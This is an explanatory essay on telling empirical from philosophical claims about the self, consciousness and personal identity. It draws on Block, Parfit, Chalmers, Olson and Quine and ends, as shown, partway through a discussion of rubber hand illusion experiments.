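# Can claims about the self be called factually correct or incorrect?

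## What "self", "consciousness" and "personal identity" mean

The self is, roughly, what a person refers to with the word "I". Philosophers have disputed its nature since antiquity, and since the late nineteenth century psychologists and then neuroscientists have studied it too. Some of what they have written has passed into ordinary talk, where people state it as fact. Here are four examples:

- "I felt the rubber hand was mine."
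- "The self is in the default mode network."
- "A perfect copy would be me."
- "There is no self."

The sentences look alike, but checking each one takes a different method. The remark about the rubber hand comes from volunteers in an experiment, who watch someone stroke a rubber hand while their own hand, hidden behind a screen, is stroked at the same moment. A volunteer who makes the remark is describing an experience, and can do so truthfully while knowing that the hand is rubber. The default mode network is a set of brain regions, in the frontal and parietal lobes, that are active when a person is awake and resting. Before anyone can look for the self there in a brain scan, they have to decide what would count as finding it. Two people could agree about every physical and mental detail of the copy and still disagree about whether it would be the original person, so more detail would not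 settle the question. "There is no self" can be the modest claim that people have no souls, or the much more surprising claim that the person saying it does not exist.

### Six senses of "self"

William James, one of the founders of psychology, distinguished three selves: a material self of body and possessions, a social self, and a spiritual self of thoughts and experiences. By the end of the twentieth century, a single scholarly exchange contained roughly 26, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. *A Pattern Theory of Self* (Gallagher, 2013) reprints a catalogue of selves that includes the semiotic self, the transparent self and "the rock bottom essential self". The philosopher Eric Olson would drop the word "self" altogether. If we keep it, six senses cover most of what people claim about the self.

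Often "self" just means the whole person, as in "I hurt myself on the stairs." Hardly anyone doubts that there are selves of this kind, but philosophers disagree about what they fundamentally are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* lists seven main proposals, including a biological organism, something like a brain, an immaterial soul, a bundle of mental states and, for a few philosophers, nothing at all. None of them is dominant, but a doctor doesn't need to choose between them to treat someone's injury.

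The *minimal self* is the bare subject, or first-person point of view, of an experience at a moment. Northoff (2013), in *Brain and self*, asks readers to suppose that they find the page boring, and then to ask who is bored. Without the reader's name, job and memories, there still seems to be someone for whom the page is boring. Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, defines this self as having no extension in time, so "I have the same self I had at school" cannot be a claim about it. The philosopher Galen Strawson accepts this, and holds that a human being has a long series of such selves, each lasting only as long as one unbroken stretch of experience. Other philosophers doubt that experience contains any such subject.

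The *narrative self* is the account a person gives of who they are, built from memories, traits and plans. A woman who thinks of herself as the one who got away from a small town has a narrative self centred on that escape. Gallagher also includes the stories that other people tell about her. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compares the narrative self to a centre of gravity, which is useful for calculation but is not a physical part of the object. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur thought it was richer and more concrete than that. Either way, it depends on memory and a grasp of time. Gallagher describes a boy, born with damage to the right hemisphere and the frontal cortex, who had almost no memory for events and no idea of how long things take. He could not put together a story with a beginning, a sequence and an end. He presumably still had experiences such as boredom, so a finding about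 the narrative self need not hold for the minimal self.

The *sense of self* is the experience of being someone, which includes feeling that one has a body, a place, control over actions and a past. A person can have some of these feelings without others. When somebody pushes you from behind, you feel that your body is moving, but not that you are moving it. Gallagher calls the feeling that remains the sense of ownership and the missing one the sense of agency. The volunteer with the rubber hand is reporting on the sense of self. Some writers treat the sense of self and the minimal self as the same thing, and Gallagher's own definition of the minimal self makes it a kind of consciousness of oneself. But it helps to distinguish them, because an experience can misrepresent things, as when a person feels that a hand is hers and it is not.

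A *self-model* is the brain's representation of the body and mind it belongs to. On this account, an amputee who still feels a missing arm has a self-model that includes the arm. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2005) includes in the model a person's current bodily sensations, emotional situation and conscious thinking. He holds that people cannot recognise it as a model while they are using it, so they seem to experience simply themselves. Much research on "the self" is about representations of this sort. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much neuroscience research on the minimal self is really about models of the organism in its surroundings, and social psychology research on narrative is often about a person's self-concept. Finding a self-model in the default mode network would therefore not be enough to show that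 the self is located there.

The last meaning of "self" is an *enduring inner substance*, or soul, which does a person's thinking, stays the same throughout life and could in principle exist without the body. René Descartes argued for it in the seventeenth century, partly on the grounds that he could conceive of himself without a body. Someone who expects to leave her body at death and go on thinking has this self in mind. Few philosophers now defend it, though many people still find it natural. People who deny that there is a self are usually denying this one. Metzinger, for example, writes that no such things as selves exist, but in the same pages accepts that organisms exist, that some have conscious self-models, and that human beings experience themselves as being someone.

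Gallagher thinks that nobody has to choose which of these is the real self. He treats "self" as a cluster concept, meaning that a self is a pattern of bodily, experiential, social, narrative and other features, none of which has to be present in every case. Whether or not he is right, a person checking a claim about the self only needs to know which sense the speaker had in mind.

### Level, content and kinds of consciousness

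The word "consciousness" has nearly as many meanings as "self". In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) sort these meanings using three distinctions, all of which are relevant to claims about the self.

Researchers distinguish the *level* of consciousness from its *content*. Level applies to a whole creature. A person is conscious when ordinarily awake, and is not conscious in dreamless sleep or a coma. Researchers dispute whether levels form one scale or several. Content is whatever the person is conscious of. Two passengers on a train may be equally awake while one hears the brakes and the other thinks about lunch. People say that the self disappears both under an anaesthetic and in deep meditation, but these claims have little in common. A patient under a full anaesthetic ideally has no experience at all, while a meditator is awake and having experiences but says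 that a familiar part of their content has gone.

*Perceptual awareness* is experience of the world and of one's body in it. It takes more than sensitivity. A phone camera and an optical smoke detector both respond to light, but there is little reason to think that either sees anything. *Self-awareness*, as Cleeremans and colleagues use the term, is the experience of being a self, and it ranges from moods and emotions to reflective thoughts about who one is. The two kinds of awareness are not sharply distinct, since the feeling that a hand is one's own seems partly perceptual.

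Other authors use a narrower notion. For the philosopher Ned Block (1995), self-consciousness means having a concept of the self and being able to use it to think about oneself. In a well-known test for it, researchers paint coloured spots on the foreheads and ears of anaesthetised apes and monkeys, then wait for them to wake up and see themselves in a mirror. Chimpanzees between 7 and 15 years old usually try to wipe the spots off, monkeys do not, and human babies do nothing similar until the second half of their second year. Block allows that the test may only measure an understanding of mirrors. He also insists that a monkey or dog that fails it still has pains, and that there is something it is like for the animal to see its reflection. So "animals have no self-awareness" might be true of dogs in Block's narrow sense and false in the wider one, where a mood is enough.

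Cleeremans and colleagues observe that consciousness research has, with exceptions, focused much more on perceptual awareness than on self-awareness. They attribute this mainly to convenience, because perception is easier to manipulate in experiments. Experimenters can flash a picture so briefly that people see it on half the trials, but they have no equally simple way to switch someone's sense of being a person on and off. When a scientific finding is said to be about consciousness and the self, it therefore matters what the participants were conscious of. A result about briefly flashed pictures may also apply to the sense of self, but this needs separate evidence.

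Block drew the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. *Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience, such as what it is like to taste a bittersweet drink or to worry about a to-do list. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state has *access consciousness* when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight of the three so that the definition does not exclude chimpanzees.

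Block uses two cases to distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. In the first, you are deep in conversation and at noon suddenly notice a pneumatic drill that has been running outside the window for some time. On Block's description, you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. He acknowledges that he is relying on introspection here, and a sceptic can reply that before noon your brain registered the sound without your experiencing it. The second case is imaginary, but it builds on a real condition. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do surprisingly well when an experimenter makes them guess between, say, an X and an O. Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt himself to guess, so that the knowledge that there is an X simply comes to him without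 any visual experience. This patient would have access consciousness of the X without phenomenal consciousness of it. Block knew of no real patient like this and claimed only that the idea makes sense.

One referee of Block's paper thought that access was what deserved the name "consciousness", while another could not see why access should count as consciousness at all. The difference between access and experience matters in practice for claims about the self, because most of the evidence is what people say. When a volunteer says that the rubber hand felt like hers, the experimenter has direct evidence that some information has reached her speech, but must infer that she had the feeling. That inference is usually reasonable for a human adult, but much less secure for a machine. Cleeremans and colleagues think that there is nothing it is like for the language model GPT-5 to hold a conversation,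 however well it does so. This is their judgement, not a test result, and they say the field still needs a general test for consciousness.

### Being the same and being exactly alike

"Same" also has two meanings, and the claim about the perfect copy uses both. The philosopher Derek Parfit explains them with billiard balls in *The unimportance of identity*. Two new white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If you paint one red, it will look different but still be the same ball. *Numerical identity* means being one and the same thing, as the ball is before and after painting, rather than being exactly alike.

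Numerical identity follows what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* calls Leibniz's Law, which says that if A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. The painted ball fits this law as long as we specify times, because the same ball was white yesterday and is red today. If a machine scans a person in a box by the door and builds a perfect duplicate in a box by the window, the original is by the door and the duplicate is not. They are therefore two people, however alike, and cannot both be the one person who walked in. Their exact likeness does not settle which of them is that person, or what to say if the machine destroys the original.

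*Personal identity*, in the sense that philosophers dispute, is what makes a person at one time numerically the same as a person at another time. Some philosophers think it consists in psychological continuity, others in the life of the organism, and others in a further fact beyond both. Outside philosophy, the phrase usually means the traits and attachments that someone regards as defining who they are, as in "identity crisis." A remark such as "My father became a different person after his stroke" could be read in either sense. The speaker means that her father has changed in ways that matter to her, not that he ceased to exist and someone else replaced him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about such remarks, saying that he has changed presupposes that he still exists.

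### True, established and not established

A claim is *true* if things are as the speaker says they are. It is *established* if the available evidence is good enough that a careful person ought to accept it. A claim can be either without being the other. Suppose a burglar's fingerprints match yours. A court may rightly conclude that you are the burglar, but somebody else could have the same prints, and the court's conclusion would then be well supported but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses fingerprints to make a related point, that evidence of who someone is differs from what makes them that person. You would survive losing your fingers. Similarly, remembering a burglary is evidence that you committed it, whether or not memory is part of what makes you the person who did.

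It is also easy to mistake "not established" for "false". Cleeremans and colleagues find no convincing evidence that dogs have reflective self-awareness, and a reader who reports this as a discovery that dogs lack it is claiming more than they found. How much a lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on why the evidence is missing, and there are four different reasons.

The answer may be *not yet known*, even though there is a way to find it. For example, a man remembers breaking his arm when he was six, but his sister says it was her arm. One of them has a false episode in their narrative self. An old hospital file would show which, but nobody has asked for it.

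Or the answer may be *not knowable by available means*. Suppose the duplicating machine causes a moment of unconsciousness and its two boxes look the same from the inside. Each person wakes with the same apparent memories and the same reasons for thinking that he is the original. If only one of them is right, neither can tell by reflecting whether he is the original. The technicians know, and there is still a fact about who is the original even if they keep quiet. An answer that is out of reach can also become knowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* recounts that murder inquiries sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Questions about experience in other species may be similar, since there is currently no direct test for it.

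Some questions are *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact makes the answer yes or no, even for someone who knew everything else. For example, neither the medical facts nor a dictionary can settle whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. Parfit (1987) describes a club that stops meeting and people who, years later, start one with the same name, the same rules and perhaps some of the old members. He thinks most people would call it an empty question whether this is the same club or another just like it, because they could know all about the members and the rules and have nothing left to find out. On his view, "Will that person be me?" is sometimes empty in the same way, although he grants that this is hard to believe about one's own future. The logician W. V. O. Quine had similar suspicions about far-fetched cases in this area, such as John Locke's story of a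 prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. We learned to use the words "same person" in a world where bodies and memories stay together, so our usage may not settle cases where they separate.

The claim that a question has no determinate answer needs an argument, and people have made it too soon. Anatomists can find where a snake's tail begins by following the snake down from its rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. Some philosophers also hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. On their view, many supposedly indeterminate questions have answers that nobody can know.

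A claim can also be *too unclear to assess*. "The self is in the default mode network" is an example, but the speaker can fix it by explaining what she means by "self". She couldn't remove indeterminacy this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the word "child". A speaker can say that he meant "offspring" and not "young person", because the word has both senses. But he can't make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" merely by intending to, so he can't eliminate the borderline cases of being a child. Likewise, if the speaker says that by "self" she meant the brain activity that goes with thinking about one's own character, neuroscientists can test her claim. If she meant the soul, she has made a different claim, which a brain scanner can't test.

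The first step in assessing a claim about the self is to replace "self", "conscious" or "same" with the sense the speaker intends, asking the speaker if that sense is unclear. The next is to ask whether any evidence could settle the claim in that sense, and then to look at the evidence people have gathered for claims of that kind. The verdict should be no stronger than that evidence allows. If the claim is not established, the verdict should include the reason why.

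## How to tell an empirical claim from a philosophical one

A claim is *empirical* if we would expect to observe different things depending on whether it is true. "I broke my arm when I was six" is empirical, because an old X-ray should look different if the claim is false. Many claims about the self are harder to classify, because a single sentence can combine a laboratory result, a choice about how to use a word and a philosophical assumption. One way to separate these is to restate the dispute without the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. If it does, the next step is to list what each side expects to observe. When someone offers a finding as proof, it also helps to identify the assumption that connects the finding to the conclusion.

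### Ban the disputed word

William James described people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk and, as the man walks round the tree, moves to keep the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because they face each other throughout. Everyone in the argument already agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they have nothing left to find out.

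In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is verbal, meaning that it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He asks them to state at least part of their disagreement without using that word. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can usually do this, since they also disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find it much harder.

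For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers replaces "X" with numbered versions, one for each meaning. Suppose Ana says that a newborn baby has a self and Ben says that it does not. By "self" Ana means a point of view from which things are felt (self-1), while Ben means a life story that its owner can tell (self-2). If they agree that newborns feel things but cannot tell a life story, the argument is over. If Ben also doubts that newborns feel anything, he and Ana have a real disagreement about whether newborns have self-1.

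Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence. Two other people might use Ana's and Ben's exact words and disagree about the facts. Agreement can be verbal too. Two people who both say "There is no self" may agree about very little if one is denying that we have souls and the other is denying that experiences have a subject.

We learn nothing more about what newborns are like by finding out whether Ana or Ben is using "self" correctly. The definition of a word can matter in other settings, such as when a court decides what counts as murder or marriage, because the decision changes people's lives.

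Banning the disputed word stops working when people run out of other words for the thing they disagree about. Imagine two people who agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, but not about whether it is conscious. Without the word "conscious", they can still argue about whether the mouse has experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. But these are near-synonyms, and if we ban them too, the pair may have no way to state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they would still disagree. He calls concepts of this kind "bedrock", and he lists "I" as another candidate. If "I" is bedrock, two people could understand each other perfectly and still disagree about the answer to "Will that person be me?"

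Chalmers warns that few words should be treated as bedrock. If two people agree about every other feature of an object but still argue about whether it is a car, nobody would say that they had reached bedrock. Even "conscious" is controversial. Daniel Dennett argues that once we know what a creature can discriminate and report, and what it can think about its own states, any further question about its consciousness is empty. *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* similarly concludes that physicalists who deny that there are conscious states and physicalists who accept them differ only about how to make an indeterminate term precise. So when people cannot restate their disagreement, that is evidence, but not proof, that it was verbal. Philosophers tend to choose their words carefully, and *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that anyone who calls one of their debates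 merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof.

### Should we drop the word "self"?

Eric Olson (1998), in *There is No Problem of the Self*, would make the ban permanent, but only for the noun, as in "the self" or "a self". He has no objection to "myself" or "self-control". He argues that there can be a philosophical problem about selves only if people share some idea of what a self is, such as a definition, a list of typical features, or at least some clear cases. The word "mind" has no agreed definition, but people mostly agree on some of its typical features and clear cases. Nearly everyone accepts that mental states are often about something, that beliefs and dreams are mental, and that earthquakes are not. Olson thinks that "self" has no agreed definition, features or clear cases.

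Olson's evidence is eight accounts of the self from philosophers and psychologists. Some of these writers say that your self is an unchanging, simple substance, the inner subject of your experiences, or just you, the person. Others say that it is something private and indescribable inside you, or an unconscious mechanism that unifies your consciousness, which could be a part of your brain. It might also be a psychological attribute, such as your image of yourself, or the sum of your experiences. Or it might be whatever you value above all else, in which case, as Olson points out, Mary's self could be her brother. He cannot find any one kind of thing that some of these writers take to be a bodily organ and others take to be a human being or a house, so he concludes that they are talking about different things.

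Olson also thinks that the word "self" causes confusion. The psychologist Richard Gregory asked whether identical twins who exchanged brains would exchange selves. We can ask which of the resulting people would be you, or whose memories each of them would have, and Olson does not see what the question about selves adds. He makes a similar complaint about Galen Strawson's series of short-lived selves. Strawson says that a self is a subject of experience, which sees and hears. But you see and hear, so if there is only one subject inside your skin, you are your self. If selves last two or three seconds, you did not exist when this paragraph began, and a great many different selves wrote Strawson's article. Olson suspects that Strawson would never have reached this view if he had asked, "What sort of thing am I?"

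The best reply is that "self" has many senses, each of which people can specify and study. Olson considers this reply and thinks it groups the "problems of the self" together only by a kind of pun, as if "the problem of property" included both the law of ownership and the metaphysical question of what properties are. If the various senses have something interesting in common, somebody ought to be able to say what it is.

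This is a good answer to anyone who treats all research on "the self" as research on one thing, but a much weaker one to a psychologist who studies the narrative self. She has a definition, typical features and clear cases, which is more than Olson asks of "mind". In his later pattern theory, Gallagher tries to supply the common idea that Olson could not find. The theory covers bodily and narrative selves fairly well, but it is hard to see how it could cover Mary's brother.

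Olson rewrites the legitimate questions without the noun "self", asking what it takes for you and me to persist through time, how "I" refers to anything, and how we know about our own psychological states. He concedes that he would have to retract his claim if someone found a legitimate question that needs the word. His position and the reply to it differ little in practice, since keeping the word as a label does little harm if the speaker can also do without it.

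### List what each answer predicts

If a disagreement remains after the ban, the next step is to write down what you would expect to observe if each answer were true. For example, two psychologists might disagree about whether people with severe memory loss still know their own personalities. They could ask a patient to rate his own patience, generosity and shyness, and ask his family to rate him on the same traits. If he knows his own personality, the two sets of ratings should roughly match, and if he has no idea, they should match no better than chance. The family could be mistaken about him, and one patient would not be enough, but the psychologists know what evidence to look for.

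Both sides of the dispute about the perfect copy expect it to answer to the original's name, recognise the original's children and insist that it has been alive for forty years. They also expect the same brain scans. If the copy's memories turned out to be faulty, both sides would conclude that the machine had not made a perfect copy. No interview or scan could therefore settle their dispute.

This conclusion applies only to data of that kind. Two theories may agree about everything people say and do but differ about something nobody has thought to measure. Showing that observation can't help therefore requires considering more than the observations that are easiest to make.

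A question that no experiment can settle may still have an answer. Chalmers mentions a dispute about whether the number of odd digits in the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is odd or even. No experiment bears on this, and little depends on it, but one side is right. Philosophers who disagree about the copy look for contradictions in each other's views, and for unwelcome consequences when those views are applied to other cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), people doing philosophy usually have all the observations they could want, but are unsure how best to accommodate them.

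### Find the bridge premise

Some questions about the self can't be settled by a finding without a *bridge premise*, a philosophical assumption that leads from the finding to the conclusion. People often leave this premise unstated and present the finding as if it settled the question by itself. Chalmers discusses philosophers who start from facts about how we use a word such as "free" and end with conclusions about freedom. He advises them to state the bridge premise explicitly and, ideally, to be ready to state the conclusion without the key word. The same advice suits people who start from facts about memory or the brain.

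A woman might say "Advanced amnesia ends the person" about her husband, who is physically well but remembers nothing from before his illness.

Her claim could be empirical or philosophical, depending on what she means by "the person." She may mean only that her husband has changed in ways that matter to her, like the woman whose father "became a different person" after his stroke. In this sense her claim is largely empirical. Interviews with him, old letters and his friends' memories are relevant evidence, and she may well be right. But she may mean literally that her husband no longer exists and that somebody else is sitting in his chair. This is a claim about numerical identity, and his doctor could reject it while agreeing with her about everything the man will say and do tomorrow.

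Her argument for the literal claim would go like this:

1. This man remembers nothing that her husband did or experienced before the illness.
2. A person alive now is the same person as someone in the past only if he remembers some of that person's life.
3. So this man is not her husband.

The statement about what he remembers is empirical, and doctors can check it. They can ask him about events that his relatives confirm, show him photographs, and look for signs that he has retained more than he can put into words. They may discover that he has lost less than his wife feared. A brain scan may help explain the loss, but even a map of every damaged cell would not show whether memory is what makes someone the same person over time.

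The bridge premise is that people persist by memory, and other views compete with it. On the biological view, the man in the chair is her husband because the same organism is still alive. The psychological view does not necessarily support her claim either, since it counts character and other mental features as well as memory. If he has kept his temper, his sense of humour and his fluent Italian, he may have enough continuity to survive. On the further-fact view, which holds that identity is something beyond both biological and psychological continuity, the doctors' findings do not settle the question. Philosophers have not agreed on one of these views, and Theodore Sider argues that the criterion of identity is unsettled.

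The argument has another gap. Even if both premises are true, it follows only that this man is not her husband. To conclude that her husband has ceased to exist, she also has to assume that nobody else is him. That assumption is safe in a hospital, but would be less safe in a story where someone had copied his memories into another body.

We can still test the bridge premise by asking what else follows from it. If it is true, she is a widow, and she has never married the man she visits. If a new drug restored his memories, her husband would apparently come back into existence. She might accept these consequences or decide that they make the premise probably false. Either way she is giving reasons, though not medical ones. Someone reporting the case carefully would say that the man has lost his memories, and that *if* people persist only by memory, her husband is gone.

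### Quine's objection

In using the test, we have so far assumed that we can tell questions about words from questions about the world. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that there is no sharp line between them. Philosophers had long distinguished *analytic* truths, which are true because of what their words mean, from *synthetic* truths, which depend on the facts. "No bachelor is married" looks analytic, while "There are brick houses on Elm Street" looks synthetic because you would have to go there and look.

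Quine asked what it means for a sentence to be true because of what its words mean. Replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns "No bachelor is married" into "No unmarried man is married", which is true by logic, but this explanation relies on synonymy, which also needs explaining. A dictionary can't make two expressions synonyms, because its editors only report how people already use them. Two expressions can also apply to the same things without being synonyms. Perhaps every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, but "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" still differ in meaning.

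Explaining analyticity in terms of necessity is roughly circular, because in the sense required here a statement is necessary only if it is analytic. This is the problem with replying that bachelors are *necessarily* unmarried men, whereas creatures with hearts merely happen to have kidneys. Quine examined other explanations, including the explicit rules of artificial languages, and thought that they all took for granted what they were supposed to explain. He concluded that nobody had drawn the boundary between analytic and synthetic statements.

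Quine also objected to the idea that predictions follow from each statement on its own. Suppose the husband fails a memory test. His wife could conclude that he has forgotten their wedding, or she could keep believing that he remembers it and suppose that he is pretending or that the clinic mixed up the results. Quine thought that we can hold on to any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision, not even a law of logic. Whether there are brick houses on Elm Street seems a question of fact, and whether abstract objects such as mathematical classes exist seems more a question of choosing a convenient way to talk. Quine thought this difference was "only one of degree" and reflected which beliefs we would be readiest to adjust.

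If he is right, we shouldn't demand that every claim about the self be either purely verbal or purely factual. We may have no way to say whether "people persist by memory" is about the meaning of "person" or about people. But claims can still differ greatly in how strongly an observation counts against them. The failed memory test is a strong reason to give up "He remembers our wedding" and hardly any reason to give up "People persist by memory". So for the part of the test that concerns predictions, it is better to ask how readily a reasonable person would give up the claim, rather than some other belief, if the observations went against it.

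Banning the disputed word also remains a usable test. Chalmers points out that a dispute between two particular people can be verbal even if there is no sentence about which every dispute would be verbal. So Ana and Ben can discover that they meant different things by the word without first finding a sentence that is true by meaning alone.

### How evidence can bear on metaphysics without settling it

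Evidence can make a philosophical position more or less credible without deciding whether it is true. A good example is physicalism, the view that everything in space and time, including the mind, is physical or made up of what is physical. Anyone who accepts it has to reject the immaterial soul. The best-known case for it is the causal argument:

1. Mental events have physical effects. You want a taxi, and your arm goes up.
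2. Every physical effect has a fully physical cause.
3. The physical effects of mental events do not regularly have two independent causes, each sufficient on its own.
4. So mental causes are not separate from physical causes.

Scientific evidence bears on the premise that physical effects have fully physical causes, and the *Naturalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how opinion about it has changed. In the early seventeenth century, the mechanical philosophers held that matter changes its motion only when other matter strikes it. Leibniz saw that this left no way for Descartes's immaterial mind to move a body. Newton's physics allowed forces other than impact, and early Newtonians recognised mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism. In the nineteenth century, the conservation of energy implied that any mental forces would have to follow strict laws. In the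 twentieth century, physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no sign of effects that ordinary physical forces could not explain.

If researchers had found nerve cells regularly firing with no physical cause, the premise would have been in serious doubt. Quantum mechanics does not obviously help the case for a soul, even if some physical events happen by chance. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, word the premise to allow for chance, saying that earlier physical conditions and laws determine every physical event in so far as anything determines it. If physical conditions fix the odds, a soul could make a difference only by changing those odds.

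All this counts against a soul that moves the body, but the argument's other premises are not physiological findings. Epiphenomenalists deny that conscious states have physical effects, so they think your brain raises your arm and your conscious wish for a taxi does nothing. Some other philosophers accept that your wish and your brain are independent causes of the same movement, each enough to produce it. Both groups expect the same recordings from nerve cells as physicalists do. The encyclopedia entry's objection to both views is that nature offers no other examples of such causal arrangements. That is a reason to prefer physicalism, but it doesn't come from nerve recordings.

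Russellian monists avoid these odd arrangements. They think that physics describes how matter behaves, and that consciousness belongs to matter's underlying nature. Philosophers disagree about whether this view is a rival to physicalism or a version of it.

Even the premise with the most evidence has critics. According to *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics*, standard versions of it do not rule out powers that emerge in complex systems and then act on the systems' physical parts, and a version that did would need more evidence. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* raises a different problem, that fundamental physics may not involve causes at all. Montero and Papineau's wording may avoid part of this problem because it mentions determination instead of causes.

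It is fair to say that physiology gives us good reason to doubt that souls move bodies. But science has not proved that there is no soul, because a soul that made no physical difference would not change any measurement. Someone can still have good reasons for rejecting that kind of soul, though some of those reasons must be philosophical.

### What a poll of philosophers can show

When an argument doesn't settle which position is right, readers may want to know what most philosophers think. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions, up from 30 in the 2009 survey. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten of the other 60. Participants could accept an answer or lean toward it, choose several answers, or write in their own. The headline percentages combine accepting with leaning.

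In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 62% of the 1,703 respondents accept or lean towards the distinction that Quine attacked, and about 26% reject it or lean against it. It would therefore be wrong to write either that philosophers agree that Quine demolished the distinction or that nobody believes him any more. A poll is good for checking claims like these about what philosophers think. For instance, none of the three main views on personal identity had a majority.

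The survey is much less useful for finding out who is right. Most philosophers could be making the same mistake, and the organisers do not claim that their results are a guide to the truth, because it is not clear that philosophers' opinions tend to converge on it. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers and 23% completed the survey, so those who answered may differ from those who did not. Outside six mainly English-speaking countries, they invited only philosophers who had published in English. They also included no questions from non-Western traditions, which is a serious omission for questions about the self because Buddhist philosophers have long argued about it.

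The questions were also very short. For this one, participants saw little more than "Analytic-synthetic distinction: yes or no?" One philosopher might answer yes because she believes in a sharp boundary. Another might answer yes because "No bachelor is married" is obviously unlike "There are brick houses on Elm Street", a difference Quine could have accepted as one of degree. A third might agree with the second but answer no, because he thinks only a sharp boundary counts as an analytic-synthetic distinction. Some of the disagreement between the 62% and the 26% may therefore be verbal, and the percentages don't show how much.

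## Claims about feeling located in a body and in control of it

Many claims about the sense of self are empirical. If someone says that stroking a rubber hand makes people feel that it is theirs, an experimenter can test this and then change one part of the procedure at a time to see what matters. Researchers have done this for the feelings of owning a body, being in a particular place and controlling one's actions. Their experiments measure how things seem to people, and people can really have a feeling that is inaccurate.

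### Feeling that a rubber hand is yours

In 1998 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described the rubber hand illusion in ten volunteers. Each volunteer rested their left arm on a table, behind a screen, and looked at a life-sized rubber left hand in front of them. For ten minutes an experimenter stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two small paintbrushes, timing the strokes to match as closely as possible. The volunteers then rated nine statements on a seven-point scale. Three described the illusion and six were controls (Litwin, Kubik and Longo, 2025, *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement*). The volunteers tended to agree that they felt the touch where they saw the brush, that the brush on the rubber hand seemed to cause the touch, and that the rubber hand felt like their own.

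In the usual control condition, the experimenter strokes the same two hands with the same brushes, but out of step. According to *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Slater and Ehrsson, 2022), the illusion starts within about 10 to 15 seconds for most people, and most people do not get it if the seen and felt strokes are more than about 300 milliseconds apart. The standard explanation is that the brain treats sights and touches that coincide as signs of a single event, and so places the touch on the visible hand.

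*Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand* (Lush, Botan and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind. Of the 353 students tested, 124 had no hint about which kind of stroking would work better. On a scale from −3 to +3, those 124 rated the illusion statements 0.9 on average after synchronous stroking and −0.7 after asynchronous stroking. The students also indicated where their hidden hand was, and their answers moved towards the rubber hand by an average of 0.93 cm after synchronous stroking and 0.38 cm after asynchronous stroking. This shift, called proprioceptive drift, is a useful check because it does not rely on anyone describing a feeling, but it does not measure ownership by itself. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt, 2026) cites evidence that people's answers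 can drift even when they do not feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

An average of 0.9 is only mild agreement, and Litwin and colleagues found another sign that the feeling is partial. They asked people to arrange 13 pictures on a screen, placing similar bodily experiences close together. The pictures stood for experiences such as the rubber hand, normal bodily feelings, an empty glove, and a hand numb from being lain on. In the 24 people they analysed, synchronous stroking put the rubber hand much further from the empty glove than asynchronous stroking did, but not reliably closer to normal bodily feelings. So "It stopped feeling like an object" may describe many people's experience better than "It felt like my hand".

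Seeing a touch later than one feels it can also weaken the feeling that one's real arm is one's own. For *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration*, Moffatt, Roel Lesur and colleagues (2025) had 87 people watch their own arm through a headset while somebody brushed it. When the video ran a second late, they felt more strongly that the arm was not theirs.

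### Is the illusion a response to suggestion?

Lush and colleagues doubted the standard explanation. Some people readily experience what others suggest to them. If they are told that their arm is too stiff to bend, it feels that way, and they do not feel that they are pretending. Lush and colleagues call this ability *phenomenological control*. A volunteer who watches two brushes moving in sync may guess what the experimenter hopes for and produce the feeling without meaning to.

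To test this, they gave all 353 students a standard suggestibility scale. The more suggestible students reported a stronger illusion, but differences in suggestibility accounted for only about 9% of the variation in ratings and 2% of the variation in drift. Lush and colleagues had also planned a more direct test, in which they told some students to expect the illusion from synchronous stroking and others from asynchronous stroking. The instructions did not change what the students expected, so the study could not show that expectation causes the illusion.

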